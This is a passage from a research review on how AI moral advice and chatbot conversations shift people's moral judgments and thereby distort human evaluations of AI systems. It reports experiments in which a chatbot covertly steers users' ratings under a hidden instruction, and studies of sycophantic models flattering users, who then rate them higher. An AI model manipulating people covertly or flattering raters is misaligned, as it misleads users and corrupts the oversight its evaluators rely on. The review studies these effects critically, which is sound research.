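The comparison of spoken and written answers doesn't depend on the direction of the index. In the human group, more than half of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. That is a very high rate compared with Asch's experiments, where participants gave the group's wrong answer only about a third of the time. The difference between spoken and written answers suggests that people agreed aloud with the group to avoid standing out, then wrote down what they thought. In the interviews, some mentioned anxiety and fear of judgment.

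With the AI, people's written answers nearly always matched what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed what people believed, not just what they were willing to say in public. This is plausible, but people who ignore the AI will also give matching answers, which is probably why the mismatch was lowest for the AI without reasons. The small mismatch does show that any influence the AI had on spoken answers carried over to the written ones. People filled in the form during the session, so their answers can't show whether any change lasted.

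One participant who had heard the AI's reasons agreed there was "something of a hint" but felt "the authorship was mine". If raters react this way, answering privately would protect them from pressure by other raters but not from an argument they have come to regard as their own.

The AI's answers were scripted recordings, so the results show how people respond to what they believe is an AI, not how persuasive any real system is. The comparison with the human group is also uneven, because several people answered on the call but only one AI voice did. All seven authors work at the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a large Russian bank that develops AI products. They declare no relevant conflicts of interest, and it isn't obvious which result would suit the bank, but an independent replication would be valuable.

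The experiment also gives a little evidence on whether advice relieves the discomfort of a hard choice. Participants reported their mood before and after the dilemmas, and negative feelings rose in all four groups, with no significant difference between people who heard answers and people who answered alone. However, most of the answers contradicted ordinary moral views, so people may have found them more disturbing than helpful.

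### Why reasons mattered in only one experiment

Participants in the American experiment judged one famous dilemma with an obvious argument on each side, while those in Moscow judged 18, some of them complicated. In one, a medical device is drawing a toxic substance out of five patients and pumping it into a sixth, and an operator has to decide whether to stop it. A sentence of explanation may help more in complicated dilemmas, because people can't as easily work out why someone would give a particular answer.

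The advisers also differed in that either pushing or not pushing is a respectable thing to advise, whereas most of the answers in Moscow were meant to be ones that people would reject. Without reasons, such an answer can look like a malfunction, and several participants assumed that the AI needed more training. A brief appeal to a moral principle might make the same answer look deliberate. The reasons would then work partly by showing that the adviser is competent, even if the listener doesn't find the argument convincing.

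The measures differed too. Krügel and colleagues compared how many people approved of pushing after opposite advice, while Venerina and colleagues measured distances on a five-point scale. Someone who moves from 1 to 2 on that scale still thinks the action is wrong, so a yes-or-no question would miss the shift.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies that help to connect the two results. They used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, such as whether to offer someone the last slice of pizza. In the third study, a language model gave good reasons, no reasons or obviously absurd reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, as Krügel and colleagues had found, but absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

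This suggests that people check whether a piece of advice seems acceptable and, if it does, follow it without weighing the argument closely. In the footbridge dilemma, a recommendation in either direction could pass that check without any reasons. In Moscow, advice that offended ordinary morality might fail the check without reasons but pass with a sentence of justification. This is a guess about why the results differ, since no single experiment here varied both the reasons and the acceptability of the verdict. An experiment that varied both, with the same participants and dilemmas, could test it.

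In the second study, participants first saw the model give either sensible advice or inappropriate, off-topic advice. Which kind they saw made no difference to how persuasive the model was afterwards. So if people in Moscow rejected the AI's bare answers, they may have done so because each answer seemed wrong when they heard it, not because they had gradually lost trust in the AI.

Landes and colleagues call this deference on a "response-by-response basis". It is unusual for deference because neither the model's record nor participants' trust in it affected its influence. The label depends mainly on the finding that good reasons did not increase the advice's influence, which could also mean that people had thought of the reasons themselves. Relief is a less plausible explanation here than in the trolley experiments, because a choice about pizza isn't very painful.

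Raters who accept anything that seems good enough would notice an absurd argument but could easily make omission errors. But the people in these studies were receiving advice rather than rating it, and a rater whose task is to find faults may read more critically.

### Distrust of AI moral advisers

People are more suspicious of AI moral advice than these results might suggest. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, each of 1,008 UK residents saw either human or AI advisers. Some advisers recommended sacrificing one person to save several, and others recommended against it. Participants rated how much they trusted each adviser.

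Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people also trusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI, less than non-utilitarian ones, especially in dilemmas involving direct harm. Participants in earlier experiments likewise had less trust in people who endorsed sacrificing someone for the greater good. One explanation is that someone who would push a man off a bridge to save others seems a less predictable and less loyal partner.

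Participants in Myers and Everett's study expected AI systems to be utilitarian, so they may distrust a system before it has given any advice. Even when they agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. Myers and Everett note that, unlike the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, their study measured opinions of the adviser, not whether the advice changed anyone's judgment of the dilemma.

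Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar reaction in a study closer to an actual rating task. In *A moral Turing test*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, raters also guessed whether a human or a language model had written each answer, and earned a small bonus for every correct guess. One author works at Google DeepMind and the other two work at universities.

Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time in one set of texts and 71% in another, which used a newer model. They agreed less with answers that they believed a machine had written, whether or not it had. But in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where someone has to cause the harm directly, they agreed more with answers that a machine had actually written.

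These findings don't contradict each other. The following made-up agreement rates produce both, if people identify 70% of the texts correctly:

| Actual author | Reader thinks a human wrote it | Reader thinks an AI wrote it | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 75% | 55% | 61% |
| Human | 55% | 35% | 49% |

If half the answers were written by humans and half by AI, people would agree with 61% of the answers they attribute to a human and 49% of those they attribute to an AI. They would also agree with 61% of the answers an AI actually wrote and 49% of those a human wrote. Readers can therefore prefer AI-written answers and still penalize answers they think an AI wrote.

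Garcia and colleagues explain the penalty as a bias against AI, perhaps because people see humans as their own group and machines as outsiders. But the researchers didn't randomly assign participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer. Disagreeing with an answer may have led participants to believe a machine wrote it, rather than the other way around. Certain kinds of argument could also affect both the disagreement and the belief. People tended to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives" and "save", and in one set of texts they also took such words as signs of a machine. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly label each text as written by a human or a machine.

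The results also varied between the two models, both from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. In personal dilemmas, the penalty for supposed AI authorship was large for the older model's texts and close to zero for the newer model's. The preference for answers that really came from an AI was significant only with the newer model. Both models are now old, so these effects may differ in size for current systems.

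### How distrust and influence can coexist

In Landes and colleagues' first study, participants read identical advice attributed to either a language model or a human philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their judgments equally in both cases.

One reason is that trusting an adviser is different from being influenced by its advice. Someone who says she trusts an AI less than a philosopher is comparing two advisers, and perhaps thinking about whose advice she would seek in future, whereas influence concerns her judgment of the dilemma. She can think poorly of chatbots in general and still find that a particular answer makes sense. The answer may also remind her of a consideration, such as the five people on the track, and disliking the source won't make her forget it.

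Distrust may also reduce influence without removing it. In the American footbridge experiments, ChatGPT's advice seemed somewhat less influential than the moral advisor's, but its influence was still large. So a rater's sincere scepticism about AI may not protect her judgment very much. It could even lower the score she gives a system while the system's answer changes her view of the dilemma. Similarly, the warning labels lowered people's opinion of a sycophantic chatbot without reliably changing their view of their own conflict.

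### What hiding the source would change

Evaluators can keep raters from penalizing answers for coming from an AI by hiding the source, which researchers call blinding. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults rated pairs of moral evaluations, believing that people had written all of them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness.

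Raters who aren't told the source of an answer can still guess it. Participants in the experiment by Garcia and colleagues used length, typing errors and first-person pronouns as clues. When the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors, participants found them harder to identify as machine-written. But they still agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine.

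Style can affect the ratings as well. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the GPT-4 experiment, attributes the preference for the model's answers to their style. The human answers in that experiment came from university students, which may have made it easier for a polished model to rate higher. Hiding the source does not remove the effect of style, because raters still see it.

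Blinding is most useful when a panel compares AI answers with human ones. If every answer comes from an AI system and the raters know it, a general dislike of AI may lower all scores by a similar amount without changing the ranking. The ranking could still be unfair if raters hold utilitarian answers against some systems more than others, or if one system's style is more obviously artificial.

Hiding the source doesn't stop the answer from influencing the rater, who still reads the same recommendation and reasons. If distrust was holding back some of the influence, hiding the source might even increase it. The larger gaps for the moral advisor are consistent with this, but participants in those groups had a flattering false description of the source rather than no description. To find out how hiding the source affects influence, researchers would need to give people opposite advice at random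 and compare how far apart their judgments are when the source is named and when it is hidden.

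## Does the influence last, and what does conversation add?

Most of the experiments described so far asked for a verdict within minutes of the advice. If the effect fades that quickly, it distorts only the rating in progress, but if it lasts for weeks, it distorts later ratings too. Suppose that in March a rater scores a system that treats white lies as harmless, and in April she scores one that treats them as wrong. If the first system has made her more relaxed about lying, she will give the second lower marks than if she had scored it first, so the comparison between the two would depend partly on the order.

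Some raters talk to the system instead of reading one fixed answer. Its replies then depend on what the rater has said, so they can address her reasons or simply agree with her.

### Two weeks after a five-minute chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an April 2026 preprint by Teng, Zhong and colleagues, describes an experiment on both questions. The final sample was 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom answered again 14 to 16 days later.

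In each of eight rounds, participants read about a minor wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved, from 1 to 9. They then chatted aloud for five minutes with the chatbot, which replied in text, and rated the same event again.

In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the event under a hidden instruction to change the person's immorality rating. It had to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it picked a direction at random for ratings of exactly 5. It was supposed to make people stricter by bringing up points such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives, and more lenient by bringing up motives and the pressure of the situation. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without revealing its aim. This made it a bit like the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers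 proposed, except that its questions were all meant to move the person's rating in one direction.

In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. The table shows the average immorality ratings from people who completed the follow-up. Only 26 of them had given a low rating for the persuasive chatbot to try to raise.

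| What the chatbot did | People | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Encouraged a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and both shifts were still statistically significant two weeks later. The ratings in the neutral rounds didn't change significantly.

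The effect on punishment was weaker. On a measure that combines both directions, the persuasive chatbot shifted punishment ratings slightly more than the neutral one did right after the chat (p = 0.026), but not two weeks later (p = 0.624). Teng and colleagues point out that the hidden instruction mentioned only immorality. If that explains the weaker effect, a chatbot can change how wrong people think an act is without changing their other beliefs about it much.

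Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people weren't aware of the manipulation. This is indirect evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

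The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is a problem because ratings tend to move that way on their own, an effect called regression to the mean. A very high rating often reflects a strong opinion plus some chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. The chance part is unlikely to repeat, so the next rating will usually be closer to the average.

As an example, suppose that a woman's settled view of the manager is a 6, but that on any given day she is equally likely to answer 4, 6 or 8:

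- If she answers 8, the chatbot encourages leniency. Her next answer will be 6 on average, so she appears to have moved 2 points in its direction.
- If she answers 4, the chatbot encourages strictness. Her next answer will again be 6 on average, so she appears to have moved 2 points in its direction.
- If she answers 6, the chatbot encourages leniency, and on average her answer stays the same.

Over the three cases, the chatbot appears to shift her rating by an average of 1.3 points, even if she ignores everything it tells her.

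The neutral rounds don't correct for this in the main analysis. They include both high and low first ratings, with an average near the middle of the scale, so the rises and falls mostly cancel. In the persuasive rounds, the researchers counted both a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one as successes, so the same movements add up.

Teng and colleagues ran an extra analysis to check for regression to the mean. They divided the neutral rounds into those with a first rating above 5 and those with one below 5, and compared each group with the persuasive rounds that had started on the same side. Right after the chat, the ratings had changed only in the persuasive rounds, and the difference was significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008). So regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate shift. People probably remembered the rating they had given five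 minutes earlier, which would reduce random variation between the two ratings.

Two weeks later, they were much less likely to remember. By then, the ratings above 5 in the neutral rounds had also fallen significantly (p = 0.005), although no chatbot had argued for leniency. The researchers attribute this fall to regression to the mean. Their evidence that the persuasion lasted is that ratings in the persuasive rounds held steady over the same two weeks.

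That doesn't follow, because if the neutral ratings fell until they caught up with the others, the persuasive chatbot would only have brought forward a change that was going to happen anyway. Ruling this out requires comparing the total change from the first rating to the last in the two kinds of round, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. Ratings in the persuasive rounds fell by 0.67 points in total, but an unknown part of that fall is regression.

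The evidence for a lasting effect is perhaps a little better for strictness, because those ratings rose by about 1.5 points in total. But the matching neutral ratings also rose somewhat after the chat, and this part of the analysis included only about 20 people.

Another weakness, which also affects the immediate shift, is that the neutral chatbot never discussed the event. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating, and five minutes of thinking about almost any event may soften a snap judgment, whichever way the chatbot pushes. A chatbot that discussed the event even-handedly would have been a better comparison. The researchers could also have randomly chosen which way the chatbot pushed each rating, as Krügel and colleagues did with their advice. Regression would then have affected both directions equally, and any difference between them would have come from the chatbot.

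### Did the effect grow over time?

The preprint's abstract also claims that the effect became stronger over the two weeks. The evidence is a rise in Cohen's d, which here should be the average change divided by its standard deviation (how much the change varied from person to person). For the stricter ratings, d supposedly rose from 1.576 just after the chat to 2.069 two weeks later, but the main text gives the second figure as 2.269.

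One of those two figures is presumably a typing error, but a more serious problem is that the numbers the paper calls Cohen's d seem to be standard deviations. The stricter ratings rose by an average of 1.25 points just after the chat. If 1.576 is the standard deviation of that change, the true d is 1.25 divided by 1.576, or 0.79, and a standard test on 26 people gives the paper's p-value of 0.001. The paper's other p-values for the immorality ratings also fit this reading.

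With this correction, d for the stricter ratings falls from 0.79 to 0.65 over the two weeks. For the more lenient ratings in the full group, it hardly changes, from 0.61 to 0.64. The effects are still fairly large for a five-minute chat, but they didn't grow. The printed figures increased because people's changes varied more after two weeks, as one would expect. The paper also reports no significant difference between the ratings just after the chat and at the follow-up.

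Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions disappeared within three days. But learning what other people think is very different from discussing a case for five minutes with someone who is trying to change your mind. A fair comparison would have a person conduct the same discussion.

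### Learning a bias from hundreds of answers

A rater may read hundreds of answers from the same system, so a small effect could build up. The best evidence for this is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024.

In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, described earlier, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers had trained an AI system on the answers of earlier participants, who chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The system amplified this bias and chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

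Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets alone and chose "more sad" for 49.9% of them. They then judged 300 more with the AI. Their first answers, before any revision, gradually came to resemble the AI's, rising from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

Participants gave these first answers before they saw what the AI had chosen for that set, so they can't have been copying it. They had picked up its general tendency and applied it to new faces. The same could happen to a rater who records her own verdict on each dilemma before reading the system's. By the 200th dilemma, the 199 answers she had already read could influence her verdict, even though she hadn't yet seen the system's answer to that one.

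Participants showed no such change when the answers came from other people. This was partly because those people were less biased than the AI, but participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants answered "more sad" only 55.3% of the time in the last block.

In a second task, participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share made people's own estimates more biased, and an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. The two influenced people about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. So repeated exposure to a good system can improve people's judgment, but people may not realise how much a bad one is affecting them.

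None of these tasks involved a moral dilemma. The closest was a question about stereotypes, in which participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were white men, they chose white men more often than before.

Moral views might be harder to shift than estimates of dots, because people have reasons for them and connect them to their other beliefs. They might also be easier to shift, because a rater never finds out that she got a dilemma wrong. The bias in the faces experiment built up within one session, which is evidence that the effect grows with exposure, but not that it lasts once the exposure stops. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a mental health review, cites the experiment as evidence that AI outputs may shape people's judgment over time.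 Reference cases could show whether this happens to moral raters' judgment.

### A chatbot that agrees with the rater

The systems in these experiments pulled people toward one answer, whereas a sycophantic system infers a person's view and agrees with it.

Suppose two raters discuss the footbridge dilemma with an AI system. One says she would push the man, and the system praises her concern for the five people on the track. The other says he wouldn't, and the system praises his respect for the man's life. Both become more confident and mark the system's answer as correct, even though they disagree with each other. Their average verdict hasn't changed, so an experiment that measured only average verdicts would not detect the influence.

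Conversation probably matters most because it lets a system adapt its answers to the rater's opinion. A system that gives one fixed answer to a neutral question has no information about that opinion until the rater starts explaining what she thinks.

The largest set of experiments on this is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first checked how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of the potentially harmful actions that users described, such as lying or forging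 a signature.

The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable". Some of these models are fairly old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next, so current rates may be lower.

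The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

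| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who got approval from the chatbot felt more justified than those who got criticism, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had got approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticized. All of these differences are statistically significant.

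The last column matters most for evaluations because here the participants were doing roughly what raters do. They rated responses higher when the responses took their side, even though the community had judged that side wrong. They didn't seem to see these responses as flattery, since they often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The sycophantic responses were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This kind of gap leads to omission errors, because a rater who feels understood has little reason to ask who was left out.

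People rated the reply lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but telling them whether it came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This matches what Landes and colleagues found for advice credited to a language model or a philosopher.

The study had no neutral group, and the critical replies may have made people less sure of themselves, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The experiments don't prove that agreement makes people more confident than they were to begin with, although that seems likely. The researchers also measured everything straight after the replies, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts.

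The live chat had a smaller effect than the single written replies, so a conversation isn't necessarily more persuasive than a short text. But the experiments differed in more than format. People know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read, and they may have formed a firm opinion years ago. People who rate moral advice are usually judging strangers' dilemmas, so they have less pride at stake but also less knowledge to draw on.

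### How often people ask a chatbot for moral verdicts

These experiments put people in situations designed by researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use instead. Its four authors, two of them from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model classify the conversations.

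One of their categories is "value judgment distortion potential", which means that a user hands moral judgments over to the AI, so that its values could replace the user's own. A conversation counts as moderate if the user regularly asks for such judgments (for example, "tell me if I'm a good person") and as severe if the user relies on the AI for them systematically ("I only trust your ethical guidance"). Anthropic's summary of the paper gives the rates:

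| Level | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Mild | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | About 1 in 2,100 |

The moderate and severe conversations total 7,883, or about 1 in 190. In nearly all of them, users had asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely objected to the answer. The verdict was most often about the character of someone in the user's life.

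These figures describe a risk, not actual changes in anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users' value judgments had become distorted, and found none in the 1.5 million conversations. But they could only detect a distortion if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone whose values changed without her noticing, so the lack of cases is very weak evidence that such distortion is rare.

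The rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where moral questions seldom come up. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share would presumably be higher among conversations about moral dilemmas, the only kind that moral raters have.

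The classifications are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person rated mild and the model rated moderate would count as a match.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. This fits the *Science* experiments, but people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and we don't know how they would have rated a different answer.

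When the conversation contained signs that the user's values or actions had actually been distorted, approval was well below average. This is partly circular, because the signs included expressions of regret. But people may well like a confident verdict when they receive it and think less of it after acting on it. Panel raters score an answer shortly after reading it and never act on it, so their scores would reflect the early approval but not the later regret.

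## What happens to an evaluation when raters have seen the system's answers?

When a system's answers change its raters' minds, its score can rise even though the answers haven't improved. Schroeder and colleagues measured such a rise in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations.

Their main material was 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five annotators read each excerpt and chose any of 20 tags that applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". The researchers normally accepted a tag if at least three of the five had chosen it.

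One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts and could accept or ignore them. The suggestions appeared as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or as options already highlighted on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's tags that the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

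| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold, the suggestions roughly doubled the overlap. Highlighting the options had the strongest effect on unanimous agreement, raising it from 8% to 38%.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the annotators' tags using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's tags that the annotators also chose) and recall (the share of the annotators' tags that the model found). This equals twice the number of matching tags divided by the total number of tags from GPT-4 and the annotators. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no matches.

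For example, suppose a model applies a tag to 20 excerpts and unaided annotators apply it to 10, including 8 that the model tagged. F1 is 16/30, or 0.53. If other annotators see the model's suggestions and apply the tag to 18 excerpts, including 16 that the model tagged, F1 rises to 32/38, or 0.84, although the model's tags are the same.

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 measured against unaided annotators' tags and 0.79 measured against the tags of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. The use of some tags also changed a great deal. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, but those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, so someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have drawn a different conclusion.

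Part of the increase may be a real improvement. With 20 tags to keep in mind, an unaided annotator can easily miss one, and a suggestion may remind her of it. The researchers could have tested this by asking new people to check the added tags, mixed in with tags that nobody had suggested.

An evaluator who looked for the usual signs of careless work by checking attention, speed and confidence would have found nothing wrong. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were no more likely to fail two easy test questions than those who didn't. They spent longer on each excerpt, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

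Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI made little difference. They rated the suggestions about equally helpful either way and took almost the same time (78.8 versus 78.0 seconds). At the usual threshold, the overlap varied by only six points across the three formats, so disclosure can have changed it by at most six points.

Applying these results to moral ratings is an inference, because the annotators labelled themes in conversations rather than judging right and wrong. They also rated how helpful and accurate the suggestions were, but those ratings weren't used to calculate GPT-4's F1 score, which came from comparing tags. The closest parallel is an evaluation that compares a model's moral verdicts with human reference labels. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might anchor less. But theme labels and moral verdicts both allow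 several plausible answers, which makes it easy to accept a suggestion.

### How two opposite systems can both pass

The hypothetical panel described earlier would split 50–50 on the footbridge dilemma unaided. If seeing a system's answer converts 30% of the raters who would have disagreed with it, 65% of the panel will agree with the system, whichever answer it gives. Two systems with opposite answers would then both pass if the evaluators require 60% agreement, although neither answer had majority support to begin with.

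If a share p of raters would agree with a verdict unaided, and reading the system's answer persuades a share c of the rest, the system's agreement rate is p + c(1 − p). When c is 0.3, any verdict that at least 43% of raters would have accepted unaided will meet the 60% agreement threshold.

If every system converts the same share of the raters who would otherwise disagree, the ranking stays the same but the differences shrink. For example, if that share is 30%, verdicts with 70% and 30% unaided support would score 79% and 51%. If one system is more persuasive than another, the ranking can reverse. A verdict with 55% unaided support and an explanation that converts 10% of the remaining raters would score 59.5% and fail. The opposite verdict, with 45% unaided support and an explanation that converts 40% of the remaining raters, would score 67% and pass.

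The 30% is hypothetical, but the trolley experiments give some idea of what is realistic. If advice for and advice against an action each convert the same share of the people who disagree, the gap in approval between the groups given each kind of advice equals that share. In the first American footbridge experiment, the gap was 38 points when ChatGPT was named as the source, which would mean the advice converted 38% of those who disagreed with it. That is probably too high, because the researchers excluded people who didn't remember the advice, and Ikeda's Japanese experiment found almost no effect on the same dilemma. So 30% is within the range of these results, but the participants were members of the public judging the dilemma, not panels rating a system.

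### Why a larger panel doesn't help

Evaluators often recruit more raters to get a more accurate result. This works for errors that vary randomly between raters, because those errors cancel out in the average. But if the system's answer shifts everyone's judgment in the same direction, adding raters doesn't remove the bias.

In the example, a panel of 100 raters would measure the system's 65% with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the evaluators couldn't be sure that it had cleared the 60% bar. With 2,000 raters, the margin would be about 2 points and they could be quite sure. But the larger panel would still measure 65%, not the 50% it would have given unaided.

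In practice, the answers' influence on raters also varies between dilemmas. A system might give a strong argument for pushing the man and a weak one about a care home. Raters who read both answers would make the same error on the first dilemma but not on the second, so their errors would be correlated.

The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much information such correlations remove. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of r, their average judgment varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters, which is the panel's effective size. With r = 0.3, 15 raters have an effective size of 15/5.2, or about 2.9. With 100 raters it rises only to 3.26, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.33. Adding raters helps so little because averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share, and 15 raters already remove most of those.

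In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to AI judges. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The first five judges accounted for 90% of that figure.

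Kohli also made a rough estimate for people, who did better. Ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. Those figures imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.17, so a panel of 15 such people would have an effective size between 4.5 and 7. Because the annotations predate ChatGPT, they suggest that human raters share some errors even when they haven't read an AI's answers. The r of 0.3 in the example is only an illustration, and it assumes that reading the same answers would increase the correlation.

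Applying the formula to moral questions requires care because errors must be measured against a standard. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people. A moral panel has no answer key, but evaluators could use the average verdict of similar people who hadn't read the system's answers. The effective size describes only how much the average varies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective size of their ten AI judges, 3.5, doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

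Ignoring the correlation can change the result of an evaluation. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counts every vote as separate evidence with one that counts each item once, however many judges voted on it. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the vote-counting test found a significant difference between two systems. An evaluator who treats 15 raters' verdicts on 40 dilemmas as 600 independent observations would make the same mistake.

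Adding dilemmas can help more than adding raters, because the errors raters share on different dilemmas may cancel out. But they won't if the system favours the same kind of answer throughout. A system that always argues for saving the greater number would push the panel toward utilitarian verdicts however many dilemmas were added.

### Why raters can agree more while the result gets worse

Evaluators usually take agreement among raters as a good sign. It is a sign of reliability, which means that different raters give similar results. Reliability is separate from validity, which means that the results measure what they are supposed to, in this case how the system's answers compare with people's own moral judgment.

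When a panel splits 50–50, two randomly chosen raters agree half the time. If seeing the system's answer persuades 60% of the raters who would have disagreed with it, 80% of the panel will back that answer and two random raters will agree 68% of the time. The higher agreement makes the panel look more reliable, but support for the answer is 30 points higher than it would have been if the raters hadn't seen it.

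Researchers often correct agreement between raters for chance, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten dilemmas each divide the panel evenly, and the system answers yes to five and no to the other five. Unaided raters would have a chance-corrected agreement of 0. If the system's answers convert 60% of the raters who would have disagreed with it on each dilemma, the figure rises to 0.36 entirely because of the system's influence.

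The suggestions had a similar effect in the tagging experiment, making it far more common for all five annotators to choose one of GPT-4's tags. Schroeder and colleagues note that showing several annotators the same suggestions automatically raises their measured agreement. Researchers could treat the increase as an improvement only if they knew that the suggestions were better than the annotators' own judgment.

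Seeing the system's answers might occasionally improve raters' judgments. If several raters have overlooked that a patient asked for secrecy, and the system's answer reminds them, agreement and validity can rise together. But the agreement figure would be the same if the raters had all accepted a bad argument.

Even unanimity can be misleading. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on about a third of the items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

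A low correlation isn't necessarily reassuring either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. This might happen on a moral panel if the system persuaded only the raters with no firm view, who could decide a close vote.

### What the ratings in the Wharton study can show

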